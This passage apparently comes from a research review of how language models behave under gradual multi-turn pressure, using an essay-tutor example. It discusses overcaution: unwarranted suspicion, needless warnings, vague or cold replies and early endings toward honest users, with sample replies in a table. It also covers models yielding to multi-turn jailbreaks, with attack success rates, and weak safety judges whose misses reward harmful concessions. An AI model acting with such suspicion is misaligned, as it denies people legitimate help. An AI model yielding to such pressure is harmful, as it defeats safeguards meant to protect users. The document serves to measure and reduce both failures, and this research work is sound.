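| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1 | 25.9 | 14.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 13.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict setting | 87.9 | 80.0 | 33.5 |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7 | 81.3 | 68.9 |

WildGuard's last figure partly reflects a formatting failure, since about 40% of its outputs at that length contained no readable verdict and were counted as wrong. Self-RedTeam used WildGuard as its training judge to score single exchanges. A developer who reused it unchanged for fifty-turn conversations could not rely on its scores. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard lost only 15 points, so the choice of judge matters a lot.

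Salmani and Lewis used only Llama Guard 4 to judge replies. It missed 44.5% of harmful texts even at 256 words, which suggests that their safe rates may be too high throughout. If it also read the whole conversation, dilution could hide more harmful replies at turn 51 than at turn 6, and the true decline would be steeper than reported. But their histories contained harmful requests, not Wikipedia passages, which could make the classifier label a harmless refusal as unsafe. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that an increasingly adversarial context may influence the scores. They mention comparing scores based on the full context with scores for each turn alone, but give no figures. Human labels on a few hundred early and late replies would show which error was larger.

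A judge that weakens with length can reverse a result. Suppose the tutor's true failure rate rises from 10% early in a conversation to 50% late, and the judge has Llama Guard 4's error rates at 256 words for the early replies and at 4,096 words for the late ones. It wrongly flags 7.4% of harmless texts at the shorter length and 1.0% at the longer one. The measured failure rates would be

$$0.555\times0.10+0.074\times0.90\approx12\%$$

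$$0.091\times0.50+0.010\times0.50\approx5\%$$

so the tutor would seem to improve while failing five times as often.

In training, the same error becomes part of the reward. If the tutor writes a paragraph at turn 40 and the judge misses it, reinforcement learning makes that concession more likely. Basing the reward on the lowest-scoring turn doesn't help, because the judge gives the missed failure a good score. Testing with the same judge would then miss the failures that training had encouraged.

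Shortening the text helps only if the relevant parts remain. When Chen and colleagues showed six classifiers only the harmful part, recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%, but it fell to 24.0% when they showed an equal amount of randomly chosen filler instead. A judge should therefore see the new reply, the request it answers and the earlier passages that bear on it, including the student's own draft in the tutor's case.

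Splitting a conversation into chunks and judging each one is simpler. One version, which adjusts its settings to the conversation's length, raised the average performance of six classifiers by 22% across five benchmarks. But judging chunks separately can't catch harm that depends on replies far apart, such as an essay written one sentence every five turns. More chunks also mean more false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless chunks and any flag fails the conversation, a harmless conversation of 20 chunks has a 64% chance of failing.

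Before relying on any judge, the developer should plant known failures and known good replies at turns 5, 20 and 50 and measure both error rates at each depth. Rearranging the earlier formula for a judge's errors then gives an estimate of the true failure rate $\alpha$ from the measured rate $m$:

$$\alpha=\frac{m-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

As before, TPR is the rate at which the judge catches real failures, and FPR is the rate at which it wrongly flags good replies. The estimate is poor if the judge is very weak. With a TPR of 9.1% and an FPR of 1.0%, an error of one percentage point in $m$ changes the estimate by about 12 percentage points, so the developer needs a better judge.

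### Remembering a rule and following it

An instruction can lose influence over a long conversation even if no one argues against it. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026), a study of how prompts change the values that models express, included a 100-turn test. The researchers told two open models, at the first turn only, to answer as someone who strongly values or strongly rejects benevolence, meaning concern for the welfare of people close to oneself. The models then answered 100 questions in random order, and the researchers repeated this 50 times for each setting.

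A judge model scored how strongly each answer expressed the value, from −10 to 10, by ranking it against texts with known scores. Averaged over blocks of 20 turns, the scores drifted towards neutral in both settings, slightly faster when the prompt had told the model to reject benevolence. The questions contained no attempt at persuasion, so a prompted value can weaken without it.

Kim and colleagues gave the models a role in a prompt, so their result doesn't show that a trained value weakens in the same way. The drift may partly be a return to the models' usual answers, and a run with no assigned role would show what those answers are. If a user tells a model to play someone who rejects kindness, a return to its trained behaviour is an improvement. The tutor's rule is at more risk because it exists only in the system prompt.

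Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, found much less loss when they tested recall. At the start of a conversation, they gave a model 12 facts and rules, such as a project's code name and an instruction never to reveal a key. Each user message then added 400 to 800 words of irrelevant or contradictory text. GPT-4o still recalled all 12 after 140 turns, which included 56,000 to 112,000 words of this added text. A DeepSeek model recalled all 12 for the full 200 turns. When the user tried to change the code name, GPT-4o pointed out the original name and asked for clarification.

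This makes it unlikely that capable models simply lose track of early instructions. But the test was easier than its length suggests. The model had to summarise the session or answer a question that depended on the 12 items, so its recent replies kept repeating them. A tutor, by contrast, doesn't restate its rule at every turn. Ma and Liu also note that retrieving facts is easier than reasoning over a long text, and their results seem to come from one conversation per model.

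The two studies are compatible because a model can still repeat an instruction when asked about it, even as the instruction influences its other answers less and less. To test the tutor for this, the developer could take one fifty-turn history and end it in two ways, by asking what the school's rule is and by asking for a paragraph. If the assistant states the rule correctly in one version and writes the paragraph in the other, forgetting the rule isn't the problem. The developer could then restate the rule just before the request to test whether it only needed to be more prominent.

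### What developers report

Developers' own tests cover newer models but often measure a whole product, which includes the trained model, a system prompt and separate monitors that can block a reply. Only the part of the result that comes from the trained model is evidence about training.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the test report released with the model, separates two of these parts. It describes the model's multi-turn behaviour as similar to Opus 4.8's, although some replies about reducing harm were longer and more detailed than they should have been. On a new set of multi-turn tests about elections, Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline replies than Opus 4.8. Adding the safety instructions from the system prompt on claude.ai, the company's chat site, improved both single-turn and multi-turn results further, compared with using the model through the API without a system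 prompt. The trained model was the same in both cases, so the instructions caused the extra improvement.

A system prompt can also compensate for a weakness in training. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports that some replies to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse. Updates to the claude.ai system prompt largely dealt with this and with some child safety problems, while the company worked on fixing them in training for later models. A system prompt is quick to change, but it moves further back in the context as a conversation grows. Such a fix needs its own survival curve because it may work at turn 5 and fail by turn 50.

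Monitors can hide the trained model's behaviour even more. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* (2026) reports that both releases use the same underlying model, but that Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block most cybersecurity tasks. Testing Fable 5.2 on those tasks would therefore reveal little about how well the model itself resists pressure. A developer can separate these effects by running the same conversations with the model alone, with its system prompt added, and with both the system prompt and monitors. In the last case, the tester should save any draft the monitors block, because a draft that breaks the rule shows that the model gave in to the pressure, even though the user never saw it.

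Anthropic updates its multi-turn tests to keep up with new tactics, according to its card for Claude Sonnet 5, so scores from different cards are comparable only if both models took the same version. In the card, Anthropic rates Sonnet 5 as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 overall, but better at raising concerns early in a conversation about a request's final aim. Raising them earlier is an improvement only if harmless users don't face more questions as a result.

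The way replies are graded can change too. *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, reports that the model gave appropriate replies in 94% of multi-turn tests about suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6. It attributes the improvement to updated graders that checked for referrals to crisis services, among other things. If so, it's unclear how much of the 30-point gain reflects better behaviour. Grading saved replies from both models with both the old and new graders would show this.

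Evaluations should also report results at turn 1 alongside any result from later turns. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. If a model like this also did worse at turn 50, the cause might have nothing to do with the length of the conversation. OpenAI's figures for long conversations, reported earlier, lack starting rates.

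Anthropic has new models continue real conversations, and the same method could test resistance at different depths with realistic histories. The developer could cut each conversation at turns 5, 20 and 50 and have every model version continue from the same points. Differences between versions at the same cut would come from the models or their prompts, since the history is identical. Differences between cuts would be harder to interpret, because the content of a real conversation usually changes as it gets longer, and people who stay for fifty turns may differ from those who leave after five.

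### Training length and test depth

No published study seems to train otherwise identical models on conversations of different lengths and then test them on longer ones. *SaFeR-Steer* uses longer conversations than most, but its tests stay within the range of lengths it trains on. Its conversations average 6.23 turns in fine-tuning, 7.28 in reinforcement learning and 6.34 in testing, and none has more than ten. Three other multi-turn datasets for models that take images average four turns.

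*SaFeR-Steer* also reports that training moved failures to later turns, which helps users whose conversations are short. But if training moved a typical failure from turn 5 to turn 12, a ten-turn test would count that as a success, while a user in a fifty-turn conversation would still encounter the failure. To tell whether training prevented failures or delayed them, developers need to measure the survival curve well beyond the length of the longest training conversation.

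The single-turn method *TRACE* provides indirect evidence that resistance can carry over to conversations longer than those in training. But it wasn't compared with a version trained on longer examples. Its success rates also cover whole conversations, so they don't show whether failures come from being deeper in the conversation or from facing more attempts.

An experiment could train three copies of one model, one on single messages, one on five-turn conversations and one on twenty-turn conversations. To keep the amount of feedback equal, each copy could get 10,000 scored replies, which would take 10,000 single messages, 2,000 five-turn conversations or 500 twenty-turn conversations. All three copies would then talk with the same simulated users for fifty turns. The most useful comparison would be the failure rate in turns 41 to 50 among conversations where the model had held its priorities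 until then. If the five-turn and twenty-turn copies failed equally often, the longer training conversations would not have been worthwhile.

A fourth copy could train on five turns of pressure that follow a long harmless history. Generating these examples would take much less compute than simulating fifty turns of pressure, because the developer can reuse the harmless part and generate only the last few replies. If this copy did as well as the one trained on twenty turns, the benefit would come mainly from practice with long histories. The training set would also need equally long histories that end in harmless requests, or the model could learn to refuse just because a conversation is long.

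## Measuring unwarranted suspicion in harmless long conversations

If nearly all the long, friendly or steadily deepening conversations in a training set are attacks, the model can learn to hold back whenever those features appear, without learning what made the attacks wrong. It will then be suspicious, without good reason, of people like the student who writes their own essay.

Most of the evidence in this section comes from requests that look harmful and from harmless tasks with a rude user. None of it concerns how a model ranks its values more broadly.

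### How training teaches the wrong cue

Suppose the tutor's developer trains the assistant on 1,000 pressured conversations and 1,000 harmless ones. Of the pressured conversations, 900 last more than five turns, but only 50 of the harmless ones do. About 95% of the long conversations are therefore pressured. An assistant that held back in every long conversation and helped in every short one would be right in 1,850 of the 2,000, so training would do little to teach it a subtler rule. But nearly all long sessions with real students are honest, and in those the assistant would wrongly hold back.

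*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found evidence of this kind of learning in single prompts. The researchers used GPT-4o to strip harmful training examples of only the words that directly express harmful intent. They call the remaining harmless wording a refusal trigger. Harmless requests that a model refused were closer to these triggers in its internal activations than harmless requests it answered. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the models had learned to refuse partly because of wording that happened to accompany harmful aims. In a conversation, a user's thanks or a request for slightly more detail could become a trigger in the same way.

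The *TRACE* that labels an action for every turn makes a similar argument about conversations. Its researchers think existing multi-turn defences mostly learn to match the attacks in their training data, so they can't reliably separate harmless conversations on sensitive subjects from escalating ones. Their own list of eleven manipulation cues shows how much the two overlap. It includes rapport-building, emotional pressure and gradual escalation. An honest student who thanks the assistant, worries about the deadline and moves from an outline to a full draft could show all three. (The method also makes the model consider a harmless interpretation before it decides what to do.)

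### Signs other than refusal

At turn 8, the honest student shares a complete draft and asks where the evidence is thin. The assistant can respond badly without refusing.

| Sign | What the assistant might write |
|---|---|
| Needless warning | "Remember that submitting work you didn't write is academic misconduct. Your second paragraph needs a source." |
| Question about motive | "Before I look at this, why do you need so much help with one essay?" |
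| Vaguer answer | "Some of your paragraphs could use stronger evidence." |
| Coldness | "Paragraph two. No source." |
| Early ending | "I think we've done enough on this essay. Good luck." |

These replies count as unwarranted suspicion because nothing the student has done justifies them, though each could be appropriate in another conversation.

A study of verbal abuse shows how much a test can miss by counting only refusals. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models harmless coding, factual, planning and writing tasks in English and Chinese. Over five turns, the simulated user went from a neutral request through frustration and insults to sustained abuse. Three judge models scored each reply separately for several kinds of withdrawal. The table gives the percentage of each model's 48 final replies that showed these kinds of withdrawal,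 for six of the eight models.

| Model | Ended the exchange | Stepped back in a milder way | Said help was still available | Did some work on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0 | 25.0 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.2 | 22.9 | 43.8 | 25.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 64.6 | 100 | 16.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 87.5 | 100 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 6.2 | 83.3 | 79.2 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 29.2 | 100 | 91.7 |

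Grok 4.5 did some work on the task in 44 of its 48 final replies, while Claude Fable 5 did so in only seven. A test that counted only ended exchanges would still give both models a perfect score. Offering to help later is also different from helping now, since both Claude models always offered later help but rarely helped right away.

These figures aren't rates of unwarranted suspicion, because withdrawing from an abusive user can be a reasonable boundary. They also provide little evidence about the effect of a long history, because the messages got worse as the conversations went on. Across all eight models, no reply ended the exchange in the first three turns, four of 384 did at turn 4, and 62 did at turn 5. In a smaller comparison, where users stayed frustrated without becoming insulting, models ended one of 64 conversations, compared with 11 of 96 abusive ones on the same tasks. Guey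 and colleagues don't treat that gap as causal, because the two sets of messages differed in several other ways. The study's separate scores are the useful part for the tutor's developer.

### Most alarms would be false

Even a model that rarely misjudges harmless users will misjudge a lot of them if hostile users are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 long conversations are hostile, and that a model correctly treats 95% of those as hostile but also treats 2% of the rest that way. The number of alarms is

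$$0.95\times1{,}000+0.02\times999{,}000=950+19{,}980=20{,}930$$

and about 95% of them are false. The share of hostile conversations is an assumption here, and it matters a great deal. In a test set that was half hostile, the same model would raise 485,000 alarms per million conversations, and only about 2% would be false. A developer who looked only at that test would think the model's suspicions were nearly always right.

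In the first example, at least half of the alarms would be correct only if the model misjudged no more than about 0.095% of harmless conversations. Checking for a rate that low takes a large test. If a model raised no false alarms in 3,000 harmless conversations, the developer could be about 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate was below 0.1%.

Developers also need to state whether a rate is per conversation or per reply, since a constant 2% chance of suspicion per reply means a 55% chance of at least one suspicious reply over forty turns.

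Some false alarms do more harm than others. A developer might accept a model asking users thousands of unnecessary questions about their purpose to prevent one person from building a weapon. Accusing 20 honest students of cheating to stop one dishonest one would be much harder to justify.

### Why single-prompt tests miss the effect

XSTest, the usual test for needless refusal, is good at finding models that react to alarming words. But each of its 250 safe prompts is given with no earlier conversation, so the test can't detect a model that becomes suspicious because a conversation is long. A model working as a tutor could answer all 250 prompts and still refuse to help an honest student at turn 40.

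Much of the training work described earlier relies on tests of this kind, including the *TRACE* that trains on single exchanges to defend against multi-turn attacks. The *TRACE* that trains on conversations reports average compliance of 93.3% on tests of needless refusal, but it describes this part of the evaluation as using a harmless but sensitive prompt, so the result doesn't show how the model treats someone who has been talking to it for an hour.

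Scoring can also miss unwarranted suspicion. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of how to reduce needless refusals, detects refusals with a filter for words that express rejection. The cold and vague replies in the table of signs contain no such words, so the filter would count them as compliance.

A longer test can measure unwarranted suspicion only if the model keeps the information that makes the requests harmless. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) uses 30 harmless scenarios with 20 prompts each. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the four models tested, fully complied with 70% of the prompts in the first five turns and 56% across all twenty, which implies about 51% in the last fifteen. But the model received the scenario only at turn 1. From turn 2, it received just the new prompt and up to four of its own latest replies. In one scenario, the model translates sentences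 into German for a language learner, and some of the sentences are about things like buying weapons. Without the scenario, such a sentence looks like a real question, and refusing to answer it is sensible. The decline may therefore have more to do with missing context than with suspicion.

### A matched test for the honest student

A better test is to make the same request at the end of a long harmless conversation and at the start of a new one. For example, the honest student might draft, revise and check the essay one section at a time, then at turn 40 paste in the finished essay and ask where the evidence is thin. The tester sends the same message, essay included, as the first message of a new conversation. The assistant has everything it needs in both cases, so it should be about equally helpful and friendly in both.

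A worse reply at turn 40 could still have causes other than suspicion. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that asking one harmless factual question first made all nine tested models less likely to answer the same final request, by 17.8 percentage points on average. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested the effect of length by asking models a question based on a false premise after different amounts of text. Claude Haiku never refused with about 2,000 tokens of context, but refused 89.6% of the time at its limit of about 128,000. The tester therefore needs several versions of the conversation before the request.

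| What comes before the student's request | What it helps to test |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The starting level of help and warmth |
| One long message of course material | The effect of length in tokens |
| 39 turns of neutral questions about other school subjects | The effect of many turns |
| 39 turns about this essay, in a neutral tone | The effect of steadily deepening requests |
| The same 39 turns, with thanks and friendly remarks | The effect of friendliness |

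All of these except the first should contain about the same number of tokens. If help declines as much after the course material as after the friendly session, length explains the decline. If it declines only after the friendly session, the assistant has probably learned to associate friendliness with pressure.

To find out whether training caused the problem, the developer runs the test on copies of the model with and without training against gradual pressure. Let $w$ be the percentage of replies that show at least one sign of suspicion. The effect of training on long conversations in particular is

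$$E=\left(w_{40}^{\text{trained}}-w_{1}^{\text{trained}}\right)-\left(w_{40}^{\text{untrained}}-w_{1}^{\text{untrained}}\right)$$

where the subscripts give the turn. Suppose the untrained copy shows suspicion in 2% of replies at turn 1 and 5% at turn 40, and the trained copy in 3% and 14%. Then $E$ is $11-3$, or 8 percentage points. Both copies should continue from the same prepared histories, because otherwise the earlier replies would differ as well. The untrained copy should also get an equal amount of ordinary fine-tuning, since almost any further training can change a model's tone.

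Vagueness is fairly easy to measure if the tester plants faults in the essay. For example, if the essay has six unsupported claims and the assistant finds five at turn 1 but three at turn 40, it has become less helpful, however polite it is. Tone needs human judgement. Two teachers could first read only the student's request and the reply, without knowing which turn or copy the reply came from, and rate how warm and specific it is. They would then read the whole conversation and decide whether anything in it justified a warning or a question about motive.

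The teachers will need written definitions with examples, because milder signs are harder to agree on. When two people coded 224 replies in the study of abuse, their agreement beyond chance was 0.82 for ended exchanges and 0.69 for milder withdrawal, where 1 is perfect. The judge models had more trouble, with an F1 against human labels of 0.84 for ended exchanges and 0.64 to 0.68 for milder withdrawal. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. A developer who relied only on a judge model to score tone would therefore get the least reliable scores for the milder signs, which refusal tests already miss.

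No published study seems to isolate how training against gradual pressure affects a model's behavior in harmless long conversations. The tests of TurnGate and TrajSafe come closest, because they used harmless conversations built to resemble attacks. But both are separate monitors, and their developers left the chat models unchanged. We therefore don't know how much unwarranted suspicion this training causes, or whether it causes any in a model also trained on enough harmless long conversations.

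### Whether an explanation restores help

A model's first doubts matter less if a user can easily resolve them. *Useless but Safe?*, published in April 2026, tested this with the seemingly harmful requests described earlier. It scored models against a checklist of the information each user needed, with 18 items on average. First replies covered at most 37.6% of the checklist. Over a whole conversation in which the user explained their purpose, models covered between 37.0% and 75.2%. When the user only objected, rephrased the request or made empty remarks, models gained just 4.6 to 19.9 percentage points over their first replies, so most of the improvement evidently came from learning the user's purpose.

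As noted earlier, 13 of the 14 models were more useful after a gradual explanation than when they knew the purpose from the start, but the comparison was uneven. The score for a conversation counts the items from all its replies, while the score for the first message counts only those from one reply. GPT-OSS-120B, for instance, scored 25.2% when it knew the purpose at once and 52.5% over several replies. The result shows that models can recover, but not that a gradual explanation works better than an immediate one.

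The model's replies also depend on how the user responds. When the user explained their purpose, the model supplied 16.4 points more of the checklist than in its average reply. When the user challenged the model or rephrased the request, it supplied 7.1 points less. This is discouraging for honest users, who may well complain before they think to explain themselves. Remarks like "I see, okay" led to the biggest drop, 16.1 points. The researchers interpret this as greater suspicion of users who pause, but a simpler explanation is that such remarks don't ask for anything.

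Some models recovered by becoming less careful. The share of conversations with at least one harmful reply rose from 7.9% after the first reply to 12.2% by the end for Claude Haiku 4.5, but from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B. The added chances for harm in a longer conversation can't explain such a large difference, because they apply to both models.

The study doesn't compare models with and without any particular training, and its conversations average only four replies. Its opening requests also look harmful, which justifies some initial caution, while the honest student gives the tutor much less reason for doubt. The tutor's developer can still borrow the idea by having the simulated student respond to any suspicious reply by explaining that they wrote every sentence themselves and asking again. The tutor should then find as many of the planted faults as it does at turn 1, and shouldn't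 raise the doubt again at turn 12. A dishonest student could give the same explanation, but that hardly matters for this request because the school allows comments on a draft.

### Refusals in longer hostile conversations

In an older Microsoft study, *SAGE*, Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025) ran 6,300 conversations with seven models, each limited to five, six or seven turns. GPT-4o refused in 13.8% of the conversations with a five-turn limit and 19.7% of those with a seven-turn limit, which might seem to show that models become more suspicious as conversations get longer.

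Every simulated user in that experiment had a harmful aim, so these refusals aren't false alarms. A longer conversation also gives the model more chances to refuse. If $r_5$ is the refusal rate with a five-turn limit, and the chance of refusal is the same at every turn, the rate with a seven-turn limit should be $1-(1-r_5)^{7/5}$. The table compares this estimate with the reported rates, in per cent.

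| Models | Five turns | Seven turns | Seven turns, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 49.7 | 58.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.8 | 19.7 | 18.8 |
| Mistral | 15.4 | 15.5 | 20.9 |
| Phi-3 | 19.1 | 24.6 | 25.7 |

Only GPT-4o refused more often than the estimate, and by less than one point. The extra turns are enough to explain the increase, so these figures are no evidence that the models grew warier of users, even hostile ones, as conversations got longer.

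### Complaints about Claude

In *The Long Conversation Problem*, Fitzgerald criticises a reminder that Anthropic inserted into long conversations with Claude, which users could read in the log of Claude's reasoning. In the passages he quotes, Anthropic tells Claude not to open with praise, to evaluate claims critically, and to avoid reinforcing a user's beliefs if there are signs of mania or psychosis. He describes Claude turning from a collaborator into a distant critic, and quotes a user whose long conversations all came to be about the reminder.

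The matched test is meant to detect this kind of coldness and suspicion, but the reminder was an instruction, not training. The essay is also one writer's opinion and contains no measurements. Fitzgerald claims that the reminder told Claude to treat long conversations as inherently suspicious, but none of the passages he quotes mentions length. Much of what he quotes is ordinary advice against sycophancy. It may have seemed hostile mainly because it arrived partway through a conversation, after the user had become used to a warmer tone. Anthropic could check this by continuing the same saved conversations with and without the reminder and having people rate the replies.

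*Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published in Fortune in May 2026, describes a milder form of early ending. Hundreds of Reddit users had described Claude telling them to rest, sometimes several times in one conversation. Some found this thoughtful and others found it annoying, especially as Claude often had the time wrong. One user said it often happened at about 8:30 in the morning. Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called the habit a "character tic" that the company hoped to fix in future models.

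Nobody has established the cause. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, suggested that Claude was repeating phrases from similar situations in its training data. Leo Derikiants, who runs an independent AI lab, proposed either a hidden system prompt or a tendency to wrap up when the conversation nearly fills the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. None of these explanations involves training against gradual pressure, and the article offers no evidence of a connection. A tester could narrow them down by separately varying the length of a harmless conversation, the time of day the user mentions and the system prompt. If the advice became more common only as the context window filled up, that would support the context-window explanation.

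## Reducing unwarranted suspicion while keeping resistance

Suppose training has made the tutoring assistant colder or vaguer towards the honest student at turn 40. The developer would normally change the training data first, then adjust the reward, then reconsider which saved version of the model to release. If suspicion is still too high, they can make the model less cautious and add a separate check outside the model.

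The evidence in this section is about harmful requests, and nearly all of it measures needless refusal with single prompts. None of it concerns a model's wider ranking of values.

### Adding harmless long conversations

In the earlier example, 900 of the 1,000 pressured conversations were long, but only 50 of the 1,000 harmless ones were. Length stops being a cue only if both groups have the same proportion of long conversations. The developer could achieve this by adding 850 long harmless conversations and removing 850 short harmless ones. With only the addition, a long conversation would be as likely to be harmless as pressured, but 950 of the 1,050 short conversations would still be harmless, so the model could learn to relax in short conversations and be more careful in long ones. Thanks, worry about a deadline and any other feature that the model could mistake for a sign of pressure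 would also need to be equally common in both groups.

Some of the added conversations should include a misunderstanding. *Useless but Safe?* compares a good refusal to repairing a conversation that has broken down, where both sides work towards an answer. In the tutor's case, the assistant might wrongly question whether the student wrote the draft, then give full comments after the student explains that they did. The developer would train the model on the comments but not on the needless question.

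### Matching them to the pressured ones

A large amount of ordinary harmless data may do little to reduce unwarranted suspicion. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* trained an "uncensored" Llama model, which rarely refused anything, to refuse harmful requests. It added about 22,000 general instructions to the training data for one version, and only 248 harmless prompts for another. Those 248 prompts were built from refusal triggers, the harmless wording left over from the harmful prompts. The table shows the results in per cent.

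| Test | Before training | With 22,000 general instructions | With 248 matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems refused | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Everyday requests refused | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Borderline harmless requests refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (Sorry-Bench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The matched prompts worked far better, though the model gave a few more harmful answers and still refused most borderline requests. The paper says that refusals fell below their starting level, but its own figures contradict this. The comparison may overstate the benefit of matching, because most developers would notice a model that refused 96% of mathematics problems and adjust the general data before going further.

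The developer can apply the same method to a whole conversation by keeping the pressured session through turn 5, including the outline, the thanks and the sample sentence, and changing turn 6 so that the student pastes in their own paragraph and asks for comments. The two versions then match almost exactly in length, tone and topic, more closely than the conversations that Shen and colleagues generated separately for TurnGate. But edited copies cover only the routes that pressured students take, so the developer also needs some harmless sessions in which the simulated student reacts freely.

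### When harmless data weakens resistance

Training on harmless examples that are close to harmful ones can also undo some of the resistance. *X-Boundary* tries to prevent this by training the model's internal activations instead of the wording of its replies. It builds on circuit breakers, which disrupt harmful answers but also disrupt answers to borderline requests, such as a question about how a drug damages the body, because the model represents both kinds of answer in much the same way.

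*X-Boundary* trains with three losses. One pushes the activations for harmful answers away from their original direction, and another keeps those for harmless answers and refusals close to where they were. The third separates refusals from borderline harmless answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sep}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\Big(0,\cos\big(A_\theta(x_i^{r}),A_0(x_i^{b})\big)\Big)$$

Here $x_i^{r}$ is a harmful request with a refusal, $x_i^{b}$ is a borderline harmless request with a helpful answer, and $A_\theta$ and $A_0$ are the activations of the model in training and the original model. A pair adds 0.6 to the sum if its two sets of activations have a cosine of 0.6, and nothing once they are at right angles. The loss acts on refusals because the rest of the training moves most harmful requests towards refusal.

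The researchers added the ingredients one at a time to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows the ActorBreaker attack's success rate and the share of harmless prompts refused on four tests, both in per cent.

| Training | ActorBreaker | XSTest | OKTest | OR-Bench | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 6.0 | 19.3 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| Single-turn attack data | 63.0 | 9.2 | 19.0 | 6.7 | 14.7 |
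| Plus multi-turn attack data | 15.5 | 20.4 | 26.0 | 34.0 | 43.7 |
| Plus borderline harmless data | 15.5 | 18.0 | 28.3 | 6.3 | 25.0 |
| Plus the separation loss | 17.5 | 10.4 | 16.7 | 5.3 | 15.0 |

The multi-turn attack data produced most of the resistance and most of the needless refusals. Adding borderline harmless data then greatly reduced these refusals on OR-Bench, which has the same source as the training prompts, but hardly reduced them on XSTest and OKTest, whose prompts people wrote by hand. The tutor's developer should therefore test on harmless sessions from a different source than the training set. The separation loss reduced needless refusals on all four tests but lowered resistance by two points.

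Adding more borderline data did not make up for leaving out the separation loss. On one model, training with 500 borderline prompts but no separation loss left the attack success rate almost as high as before training. On Mistral-7B, borderline data raised the success rate of the RedQueen attack from 11.5% to 30.0%, and the separation loss lowered it to 13.5%.

*X-Boundary* slightly overstates its result by claiming in its title to avoid compromising usability. On Llama 3 8B, it cut ActorBreaker's success rate from 58.5% to 16.5%, but refusals on PHTest rose from 13.7% to 28.7%. Average refusals across the four tests rose from 9.4% to 14.8%, still well below the 34.8% with circuit breakers and 37.2% with supervised fine-tuning.

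*TRACE*, a single-turn study, later tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B. The trained model refused 12.8% of XSTest prompts, up from 5.5% before training, and gained almost no resistance. But the test left out the multi-turn data that mattered most in the ablation.

### Rewarding help at every turn

*Trajectory Aware Reasoning for Multi-Turn Adversarial Conversation Evaluation* is the *TRACE* that labels an action for every turn. Miah, Anika and colleagues published it in August 2026. They combined harmless data with a reward for helping. Their data came from three sources:

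- 4,000 adversarial conversations from five automated attacks
- 2,400 ordinary conversations on subjects that aren't sensitive
- 600 sensitive but harmless conversations, in which a model took a harmless prompt that sounds harmful and wrote up to three earlier turns leading up to it

The conversations in the last group escalate like an attack but end in a request that the model should answer. They have at most four user messages, so the model learns little from them about long histories.

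Miah and colleagues split each conversation into one example per turn, with the history up to that point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each example "allow", "caution" or "decline" based on what the conversation had revealed so far, so the opening turns of an attack usually became examples of helping. On a sample of 200, the model's labels agreed well with those of two human annotators (a weighted kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement).

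Llama 3.1 8B first learned by supervised fine-tuning to write a private assessment before each reply. The assessment lists signs of manipulation, makes the best case for a harmless and for a hostile reading, and chooses an action. Reinforcement learning followed, with sensitive but harmless examples in every batch. A judge model scored each reply according to the action that the label called for:

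| Correct action | Useful, harmless partial answer | Empty, harmless partial answer | Bare refusal | Full harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.7 to 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Caution | 0.7 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Decline | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | −1 |

Values between 0.7 and 1 depend on the reply's length, because without that factor the model drifted towards short replies with little content. Refusing a harmless request is penalized as much as giving a harmful answer, so the model can't earn reward by refusing whenever it is unsure.

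Two entries would be wrong for the tutor. On a "caution" turn, a vague answer scores as well as a specific one of the same length, although vagueness is one of the signs of suspicion. On a "decline" turn, a bare refusal such as "I can't write that" scores higher than useful partial help, such as explaining what evidence the paragraph needs. *Refuse without Refusal* found that the refusal statement in training replies is itself a significant cause of false refusals, which is another reason to avoid rewarding stock refusals.

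The next table gives the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks against each model and the share of harmless prompts the model fully answered, both as percentages.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | PHTest answered | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 74.9 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 29.0 | 85.8 | 94.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 14.5 | 93.0 | 93.6 |
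| Trained on XGuard-Train instead | 44.4 | 83.3 | 91.6 |
| STAIR, trained on single-turn data | 31.4 | 44.1 | 62.0 |

The second stage halved the attack success rate and restored the lost helpfulness, so resistance and helpfulness don't always conflict. Two attacks that weren't in the training data succeeded only about 20% of the time. The same training lowered attack success against Qwen3-8B from 77.0% to 13.8%, but the paper reports no refusal rates for that model.

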